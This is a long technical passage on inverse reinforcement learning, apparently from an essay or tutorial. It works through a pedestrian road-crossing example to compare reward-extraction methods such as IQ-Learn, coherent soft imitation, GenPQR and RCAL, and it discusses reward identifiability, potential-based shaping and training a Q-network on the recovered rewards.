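Many reinforcement learning algorithms maximise reward without an entropy term. Given the soft rewards in the table, such an algorithm learns values of 1.82 for going and 0.55 for waiting at A, and 3 and 1.32 at B. Only one of these four values still equals its score. The resulting policy always goes, whereas the expert sometimes waits.

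Losing the mixture may do no harm, and is an improvement if the waits were lapses of attention. But the mismatch can also change which action is best. Suppose A also has a footbridge straight to the far side, with a score of 1.9. The expert would take the road 44 per cent of the time and the bridge 40 per cent. Nothing follows the bridge, so its soft reward is also 1.9. An ordinary maximiser compares 1.9 for the bridge with 1.82 for the road, and always takes the bridge. The road leads to a second choice, and the expert's score for the road includes the entropy of that choice, which the maximiser doesn't count.

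The opposite mismatch also changes the policy. If an agent maximises reward plus entropy under the rewards extracted with the top score, it goes with probability 0.66 at A and 0.78 at B. It waits too often because each wait leads to another choice, which adds entropy that the extraction made no deduction for.

Kang shows that V(s) is at least m(s) and at most m(s) plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The two extracted rewards can then differ by at most γ times that logarithm, and the resulting optimal values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much. The bound on the values is 6.2 for two actions at γ = 0.9, and 228 for ten actions at γ = 0.99. These worst cases require an expert who is close to indifferent everywhere, and the choice of formula hardly matters for a very consistent expert. With two actions, V exceeds m by 0.31 at a score gap of 1 and by less than 0.0001 at a gap of 10.

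Multiplying the entropy term by a temperature λ gives a continuous range between the two formulas, with soft value λ log Σ exp(q(s,a)/λ). Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025) point out in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that as λ falls to zero, the soft Bellman equation reduces to the ordinary one and the policy approaches an even choice among the best actions.

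An engineer can make extraction and optimisation match but has no control over whether the expert fits the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the assumption of a strictly optimal expert tolerates essentially no error about how the expert really behaves. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the entropy model can have the temperature wrong and still yield a reward that ranks all policies correctly, but it tolerates no other kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild departures from the assumed behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, and the departures of real pedestrians are surely larger than that.

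### IQ-Learn: training the scores with the transitions

A plain classifier ignores where actions lead. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, brought the transitions into training while still learning only one function. Many inverse methods of the time trained two networks against each other, one looking for a reward under which the expert beats the current policy and the other improving that policy, and this was often unstable. Garg and colleagues noticed that a score function already determines both, the reward through the soft inverse Bellman equation and the policy through the softmax rule. They therefore search over scores alone, maximising

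E_expert[ φ( q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s₀) ].

The expression inside φ is the extracted reward on the expert's steps. V(s₀) is the most reward plus entropy that any policy could collect from the starting state s₀. The objective is therefore higher for scores under which the expert does nearly as well as any policy could. A typical choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4c), which penalises large rewards by an amount that depends on the constant c. The objective is concave in q and has a single maximum.

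When only the expert's recording is available, the method estimates the second term from the same recording, and the task becomes to minimise

−E[ q(s,a) − V(s) ] + (1/4c) E[ ( q(s,a) − γ V(s') )² ].

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the second penalises the squared extracted reward. Garg and colleagues recover Piot and colleagues' penalised classifier as a special case.

The penalty has a large effect on the reward. One example is a single recorded crossing, from A to B to the far side, with the score gaps held at 1 and 1.5. State offsets can't change the first term, so the penalty determines them. The penalty is zero when the scores are 0.18 and −0.82 at A, and 0 and −1.5 at B. Both recorded steps then have a reward of 0, instead of −0.88 and 3, while the waits get −1.26 and −1.68. Under this reward, the pedestrian gains nothing by arriving and crosses only to avoid waiting.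 The action probabilities are the same as before.

As a way of imitating, the method did very well. From one demonstration, a simulated humanoid scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while the adversarial method GAIL reached 233. With 20 demonstrations on Atari games, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, in about 300,000 steps, where ordinary reinforcement learning takes over a million. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. That is striking for a quantity the training never saw, though it is one task, and correlation ignores both scale and any constant added to the reward. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they don't transfer easily to a changed one. (*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same objective for γ = 1 and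 deterministic transitions, the case that matters for language models.)

### Coherent soft imitation learning: a reward from the copy

It would be natural to start IQ-Learn from a cloned policy and let it improve. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, tried this and found that the method quickly unlearned the clone, because the reward it started from was random. They proposed a reward under which the clone is optimal from the beginning:

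r̃(s,a) = α ( log π(a|s) − log p(a|s) ),

where π is the cloned policy, p is a uniform choice among the actions and α is a temperature. An action gets a positive reward if the expert takes it more often than chance. With α = 1, the pedestrian gets 0.38 for going and −0.62 for waiting at A, and 0.49 and −1.01 at B. This reward differs from the one in the soft inverse Bellman equation only by the terms V(s) and γ E[V(s')], a kind of change called potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy as it was.

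The training that follows penalises the policy for moving away from p instead of rewarding it for entropy. If later states have zero value, the soft value of a state is α times the logarithm of the average of exp(r̃/α) under p. That average is the sum of the cloned probabilities, which is 1, so the soft value is 0 in every state, consistent with the assumption. The clone is therefore optimal wherever its actions lead, and more training at the same temperature would leave it unchanged. To improve on it, Watson and colleagues lower the temperature for the reinforcement learning stage. This increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, giving the agent an incentive to plan a route back to states where it has learned what the expert would do.

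This works only if r̃ is close to zero in states the expert never visited, which requires the clone to spread its probability evenly over actions there. Ordinary networks don't do this. For continuous actions, they tend to give high probability to an extreme action, which the reward would then encourage. Watson and colleagues use a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, which makes the policy fall back towards p away from the data.

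They also had trouble with robot tasks that end on success. Their rewards were mostly positive, which gave the agent a reason never to finish, as Klein's expert-only rule can. Their remedy subtracts an upper bound on the reward, so that every step is penalized. In the road example, subtracting log 2, the largest possible reward with two actions, makes the optimal policy at α = 1 go with probability 0.84 at A and 0.90 at B. The agent now gains by finishing sooner, so the clone is no longer exactly optimal.

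In small grid-like problems with known dynamics, Watson and colleagues trained every method without wind and then tested it both without and with a random disturbance:

| Problem | Expert | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Coherent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Several goals, wind | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| One goal | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
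| One goal, wind | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

In the last row, wind pushed the policies off the expert's path. Cloning and IQ-Learn, which had matched the expert perfectly in calm conditions, failed almost completely. The coherent reward kept most of the expert's performance, although GAIL did about as well, with 0.043. On simulated tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, the adversarial methods did poorly, while the coherent method matched or beat cloning. The coherent method could not solve an image-based task of fitting a nut onto a square peg, where the clone had also failed despite plenty of demonstrations.

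*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applies the idea to pi-0.5, a much larger pretrained model that turns camera images into robot movements. The method keeps pi-0.5 frozen, trains a small policy to clone the demonstrations, and computes the coherent reward from that policy. The robot then carries out the average of the two models' actions while reinforcement learning improves the small one. Success reached at least 90 per cent on five of six simulated manipulation tasks, including a threading task where it rose from 14 to 92 per cent, but a long assembly task hardly improved. The method was the only one tested that avoided an early drop in performance on every task.

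A real arm learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly after about 28 minutes of practice, while pi-0.5 succeeded only about 50 per cent of the time after training on the same number of extra demonstration samples. These results are good evidence that the reward works as a training signal, but in simulation the agent also had information from outside the demonstrations. A success signal from the environment ended each episode, and when every step has a negative reward, the agent can learn a good deal about the goal from when episodes end. The closest baseline also differed in both the reward and the penalty for leaving the clone, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

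### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gets the missing offset from a linear equation. Its algorithm, GenPQR, needs one additional assumption to make the reward unique: a reference policy μ, and for each state a number g(s) that the average reward under μ must equal. The user might, for instance, declare that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. The steps are:

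1. Fit û(s,a) ≈ log π(a|s) with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. Solve Q(s,a) = û(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ μ(a'|s') Q(s',a') ], where the sum runs over the next actions a'.
3. Compute the reward r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a'|s) Q(s,a') + g(s).

The equation in step 2 is linear in Q because μ is fixed, which keeps out any maximum or logarithm of a sum. Repeated regression can therefore solve it. The algorithm starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a regressor to the results, and repeats with the new Q. At the solution, the soft value that the classifier left out is the negative of the average of Q under μ.

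If we fix the reward for waiting at 0 in both places, the solution gives rewards of −2.49 for going at A and 16.81 for going at B. The reward at B is so large because the only penalty for waiting there is now the tenth of future value lost to discounting, and that tenth must account for a score gap of 1.5. Fixing the waiting rewards at −1.08 for A and −1.38 for B would have recovered the original rewards for going, −0.88 and 3.

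Up to constants and logarithms, the error in the recovered reward, averaged over the expert's states and actions, is at most

√(C₁ C₂)/(1 − γ) × [ ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n)) ].

Here n is the number of transitions, d_Q and d_π measure the complexity of the regressor and the classifier, and ε is the error that remains because the regressor can't represent the exact targets. C₁ is the largest ratio between an action's probability under μ and under the expert. C₂ includes this ratio and also measures how well the data cover the states that μ would reach, and p is the smallest probability of any action. For the pedestrian, with μ always waiting, C₁ is 1/0.18, or about 5.5. If the pedestrian waited only one time in a thousand, C₁ would be 1,000 and p would be 0.001. This method therefore has the most difficulty recovering a reward from a nearly consistent expert, even though such an expert is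 the easiest to imitate.

The experiments used a simulated problem with continuous states, five actions and γ = 0.9, in which one action, the anchor, truly had a reward of zero. The main rival was DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of its solution only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. Both methods received the same estimated policy:

| Expert trajectories | Anchor action | DeepPQR, squared error | GenPQR, squared error |
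|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | rare | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | rare | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | common | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.37 when the first step was plain cloning and 0.63 when it was a more elaborate adversarial method, which is encouraging for anyone who has only a classifier. Using the log-probabilities themselves as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

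I read these as tests of estimation only, because the simulated expert followed the softmax rule and the algorithm knew the true reward of the anchor action. The neural version ran only eight rounds of regression. At γ = 0.9, eight exact rounds starting from zero would give a reward of 9.5 for going at B instead of 16.8, so I would check that the rounds have converged before interpreting the size of a reward.

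### How much data the two steps need

Belomestny and colleagues analyse a similar two-step method. They fit the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty on complexity, and then, out of all the rewards that explain this policy, choose the one with the smallest mean square. If all four state-action pairs count equally, this gives the pedestrian a third reward function:

| State and action | From the original scores | Waiting fixed at 0 | Smallest mean square |
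|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | −0.88 | −2.49 | 0.13 |
| A, wait | −1.08 | 0 | −1.23 |
| B, go | 3 | 16.81 | 0.28 |
| B, wait | −1.38 | 0 | −1.65 |

An agent that maximises reward plus entropy behaves identically under all three.

Belomestny and colleagues mainly show how fast the estimate approaches this least-squares reward as data accumulate. The data are N consecutive steps of one long recording. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the effective sample size is N divided by the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its earlier state. If the states have d dimensions and the action values have smoothness β (roughly, the number of times they can be differentiated), the squared error shrinks like N to the power −2β/(2β + d). With d = 5, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data if β = 1, and less than three times as much if β = 5. They also prove that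 no estimator can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are known, and the least-squares reward it targets may be far from what the expert wanted.

A single number is easier to estimate than a whole reward function. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) construct confidence intervals for quantities such as the return of a different policy, or the return the expert would get if some actions were unavailable. Plugging a flexible classifier's output into a formula gives a biased estimate, so they add a correction for errors in the estimated policy and transitions. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, provided the first-stage estimates are accurate enough, every action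 has a probability safely above zero and the discount is known. The intervals account only for sampling error. If the expert doesn't choose by the softmax rule, more data will narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the expert's actual reward.

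## Why many different rewards fit the same policy

We have now extracted several quite different rewards from the pedestrian's behaviour. Some give a positive value for reaching the far side, and others only penalise waiting. Much of the difference comes from the state offset b(s), a number that training can add to every score in state s without changing any prediction.

### How an offset becomes shaping

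Adding b(s) to every score in a state also raises the state's top score by b(s). The inverse Bellman equation then gives a new reward,

r'(s,a) = q(s,a) + b(s) − γ E[ m(s') + b(s') ] = r(s,a) + b(s) − γ E[ b(s') ].

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. An offset is therefore shaping with Φ = −b. Ng, Harada and Russell (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999) proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other addition to the reward may lead to a suboptimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

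Shaping doesn't change how policies rank because its terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds b(s₀) − γb(s₁), the second adds γb(s₁) − γ²b(s₂), and so on. If the end state has an offset of 0, only b(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy run from s₀.

Adding 5 to both scores at A changes them to 7 and 6. The reward for going from A becomes 7 − 0.9 × 3 = 4.3, and the reward for waiting there becomes 6 − 0.9 × 7 = −0.3. Crossing without delay now returns 4.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 7 instead of 2, and waiting at the kerb forever returns −3 instead of −8. Both totals have risen by 5, so going is still better by 10. But the largest reward is now for leaving the kerb. Other offsets suggest other motives:

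| Offset at A, B | A, go | A, wait | B, go | B, wait | What the reward seems to be about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 3 | −1.2 | reaching the far side |
| 5, 0 | 4.3 | −0.3 | 3 | −1.2 | mostly leaving the kerb |
| 0, −3 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.5 | only leaving the kerb |
| −2, −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | avoiding delay |

The last row subtracts each state's top score, so every reward is the negative of the score gap. More demonstrations in the same environment would not help choose between the four rows.

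### Scale and unobserved gaps

Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies every extracted reward by the same number, and Ng and colleagues' result also covers this change. So for an expert who always takes the best action, a reward of 3 for arriving is meaningful only in comparison with the other rewards.

Scale does affect an expert who follows the softmax rule. If the soft rewards for the road crossing double and the temperature stays at 1, the pedestrian goes with probability 0.92 at A and 0.97 at B, instead of 0.73 and 0.82. Doubling the temperature as well would restore the original probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the reward's scale and the temperature cannot be determined separately from the data, so they set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

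If an expert never errs, the sizes of the gaps between action scores are unknown, as well as the offsets and scale. If the classifier had scored waiting at B at 2.5 instead of 1.5, the pedestrian's choices would fit just as well, but the reward for waiting there would be −0.2 instead of −1.2. Under the original reward, never leaving the kerb returns −8 and walking to the middle and staying there returns −11.5. Under the new reward, the second return rises to −2.5, which reverses the ranking of these two bad policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, except in problems with a single state and two actions, rewards with exactly the same optimal policies can rank the remaining policies differently.

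With a softmax expert, the action probabilities determine the gaps but not the whole reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count what is left. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. They prove that these unknowns are the soft values, and that for any choice of values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. The road crossing has four rewards, two observed probabilities and two free values. Economists knew this earlier, and Kang traces it to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar on discrete-choice models. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, and adds that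 rewards can be anything in places the expert never reaches.

### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

Since the soft values are free, they can all be zero. The reward is then

r(s,a) = log π(a|s),

which for the pedestrian means −0.31 for going and −1.31 for waiting at A, and −0.20 and −1.70 at B. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this is a valid reward for any softmax expert. Its soft value is 0 everywhere for the same reason as with the coherent reward: the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. In the terms used above, the offset is −V(s).

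This reward does not depend on where actions lead. A pedestrian who plans several steps ahead to reach the far side can have the same action probabilities as one who just dislikes standing still at that moment. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume the expert is like the second pedestrian, because they make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward alone.

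The reward is still exact for comparing policies in the same environment. Starting from A, always going beats always waiting by 12.64, whether we use these logarithms or the soft rewards extracted from the original scores. However, the expert must give every action some probability. If the pedestrian never waits, the reward for waiting is minus infinity, and an engineer has to set a minimum probability, which then determines how bad waiting appears.

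### Fixing a reward in each state

Because each state has one free number, one extra condition per state is enough to select a reward. Economists usually fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing. The classic case is John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines, which sets one action's reward to zero in every state. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts economists, who mainly try to understand the world, with reinforcement-learning researchers, who try to act in it. This difference may explain why economists were the first to take such conditions seriously.

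For the pedestrian, waiting leads back to the same state, so an offset b(s) changes the reward for waiting by b(s) − 0.9 b(s), or a tenth of b(s). Raising the soft rewards for waiting from −1.08 and −1.38 to 0 therefore takes offsets of 10.8 at A and 13.8 at B. These offsets produce the reward of 16.81 for going at B found earlier. If going has the fixed reward of 0 instead, the offsets are only −1.82 and −3, and the waits get −1.26 and −1.68. IQ-Learn's penalty selected this same reward. So the pedestrian crosses either to gain a large reward or to avoid a small negative reward for each wait, depending on which action the analyst gave a reward of 0.

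Outside data can make the choice less arbitrary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* fixes an average reward, which may be measurable even when the rewards of individual actions are not. Hospital records, for instance, might contain patients' outcomes under standard care. In a simulation with 20 actions, one data set had 2,500 trajectories with states and actions but no rewards, and a second had states and noisy rewards but no actions. With 100 trajectories in the second set, using it worked no better than knowing that one action's reward was zero. With 5,000, the squared error in the reward fell from 0.44 to 0.21, and it was lower in all 100 repetitions. However, the simulated people behaved identically in both sets, which may not be true of hospital patients from different sources.

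We can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. According to Kang, this determines the reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential produces a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state. The road crossing meets this condition, and the only such reward is −1.59 for each step at the kerb and −1.87 for each step in the road. These values are plausible for a pedestrian, but they depend on the assumption as much as on the behaviour.

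Among the rewards that fit, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) selects the one that maximises the difference in return between the demonstrators and a policy known to be bad. This at least excludes a constant reward, which a linear-programming solver might otherwise return because of how it breaks ties.

### Observing the expert in more than one setting

A score combines an action's immediate reward with the value of what follows. Changing how much the future counts (the discount) or where actions lead (the transitions) can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that if two softmax experts share a reward but have different discounts or sufficiently different transitions, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

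Suppose a second, less patient pedestrian has the same soft rewards as the first but a discount of 0.5. This pedestrian goes 78 per cent of the time at A and 95 per cent at B. An observer knows both sets of probabilities and both discounts, but not the rewards. Let V and V₂ be the two pedestrians' soft values at B. Each reward equals the logarithm of the action's probability, plus the soft value of the present state, minus the discounted soft value of the next. Because the two pedestrians share their rewards, going and waiting at B give two equations:

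−0.201 + V = −0.056 + V₂

−1.701 + 0.1 V = −2.909 + 0.5 V₂

The solution is V = 3.20 and V₂ = 3.06, so the reward for going at B is 3.20 − 0.20 = 3, its original value. The reward is fully determined here, without even an unknown constant, because the crossing ends in a state whose value is 0.

Solving for V involves dividing by the difference between the discounts, which is 0.4. If the second discount were 0.89, the divisor would be 0.01, and the same small error in the second equation would cause an error in V 40 times as large. Cao and colleagues note more generally that whether the method works in practice depends on how sensitive the system of equations is to errors in the estimated policies and transitions. The method also requires knowing the discounts, and finding two people with the same reward and measurably different patience seems harder than finding one person on two different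 roads.

A known deadline can replace the second setting. As the deadline approaches, fewer future rewards remain, so the expert's action probabilities change even though the reward doesn't. Cao and colleagues show that if the final reward is known, these changes determine the rest of the reward up to a constant, provided the states are well enough connected and the actions varied enough. When moves are deterministic, three conditions are enough: the starting state has an action that stays put, as the kerb does; every state can be reached from the starting state; and the deadline is at least one step longer than the shortest route to the farthest state.

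The learned reward also depends on which environments the expert works in. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments in which a learner taught only in the first learns a reward that works in both, while one taught only in the second can fail in the first. Even unlimited ideal feedback in the second environment would not fix this, because some of the relevant comparisons never arise there. The same dependence on layout appeared across 200 randomly generated layouts.

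### Assuming that the reward is sparse: RCAL

Without a second environment or a neutral action, an engineer can still prefer rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Piot and colleagues built this preference into the classifier's training in RCAL, short for Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning. To the large-margin loss they add

λ × the average of | q(s,a) − γ m(s') |

over a set of recorded transitions. Each term is the absolute value of the reward that the scores imply on one transition. The transitions can come from the expert alone or include other behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

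With the four transitions of the road crossing in the record and λ = 0.1, the best scores are 0 for going and −1 for waiting in both places, and the implied rewards have the same values. A sparser reward, with 11.1 for reaching the far side and 0 for everything else, also satisfies the margin. It has one non-zero entry instead of two, but its absolute values add up to 11.1 instead of 2. The penalty measures total size, not the number of non-zero rewards, so it favours small local negative rewards over a large distant positive one. If the pedestrian cares only about arriving, RCAL selects the wrong reward here.

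Random transitions bias RCAL's penalty because RCAL takes absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative samples don't cancel. In the earlier version with traffic, going from A had an implied reward of −0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. The average is −0.52, so the exact penalty would be 0.52, but RCAL gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Even an action with an average reward of zero incurs a penalty if its possible next states have different top scores.

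Piot and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to argue that the bias is acceptable. The average absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so scores with a small penalty must, given enough data, have a small reward. The converse is false, because a sparse reward can still have a large penalty, and the method may reject it in a very random environment.

The penalised loss is also not convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Piot and colleagues minimise it by boosting, building the score function as a sum of 30 small decision trees. RCAL then chooses the action with the highest score in each state, without training a policy on the implied reward.

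They tested it on the highway problem with five expert trajectories of varying length, repeating each experiment 100 times and measuring the average shortfall from the expert's return. With the expert's data alone, RCAL did better than the same boosted classifier without the penalty. SCIRL and Relative Entropy did badly because the algorithm meant to turn their rewards into policies failed to converge. That algorithm worked once 100 random ten-step trajectories were added. SCIRL then matched RCAL, though RCAL still reached its best performance with less expert data, and both did far better than the classifier without the penalty.

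A second test used 100 Garnets, which are randomly generated decision problems. They had up to 100,000 states, a tenth of which carried a reward of 1, and each action could lead to several neighbouring states. With expert data alone, RCAL performed best, but only slightly better than the plain boosted classifier. Adding random trajectories gave it a large lead.

The penalty therefore helps a classifier use transitions it would otherwise ignore. The evidence that it helps because of sparsity is weaker, because all the Garnets had sparse rewards, the highway reward was fairly sparse too, and Piot and colleagues did not compare the absolute value with an alternative such as a squared penalty. The test scores came from greedy play, so they also don't show whether the implied rewards resembled the true ones.

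### Where the choice of reward matters

Exact optimisation in the original environment produces the same policy for every row of the table of offsets. An engineer who can optimise exactly and only wants to reproduce the behaviour has no reason to prefer one row over another.

The offset matters when data is limited. In the version with traffic, the two possible reward samples for going from A differ by 0.9. Adding 5 to the scores at A changes the samples to 4.3 and 0.7, which differ by 3.6, so estimating the average to the same accuracy takes 16 times as many samples. Offsets can also delay learning. Adding 5 to the scores at B gives a reward of −5.2 for stepping off the kerb and 8 for completing the crossing, so a learner prefers to wait until it has discovered the value of reaching B. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that learning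 from a shaped reward involves the same updates as learning from the unshaped reward with the potential as the starting values. An offset of 5 at B is therefore equivalent to starting the values there 5 too low, while subtracting the top scores is equivalent to starting each state at the value of its best action.

Changed dynamics are more serious. Suppose a traffic warden sends anyone who waits at B back to the kerb. Under the original extracted reward, crossing is still best. Under the reward with 5 added at A, frozen as a function of state and action, stepping into the road gives 4.3 and being sent back gives −1.2. Repeating this forever returns about 17, while crossing returns 7, so the best policy never reaches the other side. The offset terms no longer cancel, because the frozen reward for waiting at B still uses the old next state.

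Changing the discount has a similar effect. With 10 added at A, the rewards there are 9.3 for going and 0.2 for waiting. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever returns 2 and crossing returns 12. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever returns 20 and crossing returns about 12.3, so the pedestrian never leaves the kerb. If the offset were 5 instead of 10, the pedestrian would still cross. This is a practical argument for conditions that keep the rewards small.

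*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no method based on the usual models of the expert can guarantee transfer. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well will be as different as two rewards can be in the new environment, by a measure that ignores shaping. The same holds for any change of discount, as long as actions affect where the agent goes. These are worst cases. The result for transitions allows rewards that depend on the next state, so they can have arbitrary values for moves that the old environment never produced. A sensible condition on the reward may avoid such extremes, but we can't test that condition using the expert's behaviour in the old environment.

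## Training a policy on the extracted reward

For the road crossing, value iteration found the best policy in three passes over a table. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so the usual tool is a deep Q-network, which takes in the last few frames and outputs an estimated value for each action. Mnih and colleagues trained theirs on changes in the game score. An apprentice has no score, so a program computes the reward from the classifier, and the training loop becomes:

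1. In state s, the agent takes the action with the highest value in the new network, or sometimes a random action so that it keeps exploring.
2. The game moves to state s'. The program runs the frozen classifier on both states and labels the transition with r̂ = q(s,a) − γ m(s'), or with the fitted reward R̂(s,a) if there is one.
3. The program stores the two states, the action, the reward and whether the game ended.
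4. It draws a random batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each, r̂ + γ max over a' of Q(s',a'), where Q is the new network. If the game ended, the target is r̂ alone. It then adjusts the network to bring Q(s,a) closer to the target.

Mnih and colleagues stored the last million transitions and trained for ten million frames in batches of 32. They drew the batches at random because neighbouring frames are very similar, and because an agent that learns only from its latest play can get stuck in a loop in which its current policy determines what it learns next.

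### What the new network can learn

The greedy policy of q is already optimal for the exact extracted reward, so it isn't obvious what this training is for. Putting the formula for r̂ into the target gives

target = q(s,a) + γ [ max over a' of Q(s',a') − m(s') ].

If the new network already equals q, the bracket is zero and every target equals the network's current score. A network initialized from the classifier's weights therefore learns nothing. With any other initialization, the bracket contains the network's current errors, which γ shrinks at each update, and training slowly copies q into the network.

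Random transitions don't change this. In the version of the road crossing with traffic, going from A gave r̂ = −0.7 when the pedestrian reached B and 0.2 when traffic held the pedestrian back. Once the new network equals q, the targets are −0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 2 and 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. With the fitted reward of −0.52, the targets would be 2.18 and 1.28, which average 2 over many transitions but still vary. The sampled reward is noisier than the fitted one but gives steadier targets near the solution.

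The copy includes the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the pedestrian can end up at C, another spot in the middle of the road, which the expert never visited. "Go" leads from C to the far side, but the classifier scores it 0 and scores waiting 1. The extracted rewards are 0 for going and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for waiting, so waiting forever has a return of 1 and is the best policy. More practice at C only reinforces this result in the new network.

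An improvement requires a reward that differs from the exact one. A regressor trained only on transitions from A and B might treat C as similar to B and predict rewards of about 3 for going and −1.2 for waiting, and a policy trained on those rewards would cross. But if the regressor's data include transitions from C, they contain the same mistaken rewards of 0 and 0.1. A classifier that treated C as similar to B would also have chosen correctly to begin with. The regressor therefore helps only if it generalises better than the classifier, which is plausible when the reward is a simpler function of the state than the long-run value is.

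Regressors can also generalise from the wrong cue. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward networks fitted to Atari frames by regression on known rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network relied most consistently on the on-screen score display, where any pixel change reveals a reward. Without the display, its output became much noisier, although a policy trained on the noisier output did about as well. A classifier or regressor for an apprentice could use the same cue, so an experiment that claims not to use the game score should also remove it from the screen.

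The new network's starting values affect how quickly it learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward of 0 for the best action in each state and less than 0 for the others. Subtracting each state's top score before extraction gives the same kind of reward. On a 25-by-25 grid, a learner whose values started at 0 converged quickly, but learners that started at 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the best one. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it.

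### When a reward does better than a copy

Piot and colleagues' comparison of copying and inverse methods is the most direct evidence on where a gain comes from, partly because of how they tested. They measured how far each method fell short of the expert, weighting all states equally and using a discount factor of 0.99. In nearly every problem, those states must have included some that were missing from the shortest recordings.

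Their classifier had a separate score for each state and action, and a penalty on the squared size of the scores. In a state missing from the recording, this loss is lowest when all the scores are zero, so the classifier's choice there is arbitrary. The inverse methods' exact planner could still find a route from such a state to the reward. This probably explains much of their advantage over the classifier when rewards were sparse or depended only on the state. A neural network shares weights between states, so it would do better than an arbitrary choice, and the advantage over a modern classifier may be smaller.

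The proof of their bound for copying helps explain why the theory favoured copying anyway. Each time the classifier disagrees with the expert, the loss is at most 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference between two action values. The discounted number of disagreements along the expert's path is ε/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by the maximum loss gives the bound. The proof assumes that every disagreement causes the maximum loss, so it doesn't distinguish between dense and sparse rewards. It also requires the training and test states to follow the same distribution, which they didn't in the experiments. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of why inverse methods do better with some kinds of reward.

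A separate reward seems most useful when mistakes have serious consequences, the agent will often reach states outside the expert's recordings, and someone can optimise the reward well. The last condition is hard to meet in games. *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Games* (2022), by Markovikj, who had earlier co-written the Freeway paper, proposes a method for learning Atari games from video frames without a reward function. According to its abstract, the results are not comparable with the state of the art in reinforcement learning, but the approach is promising.

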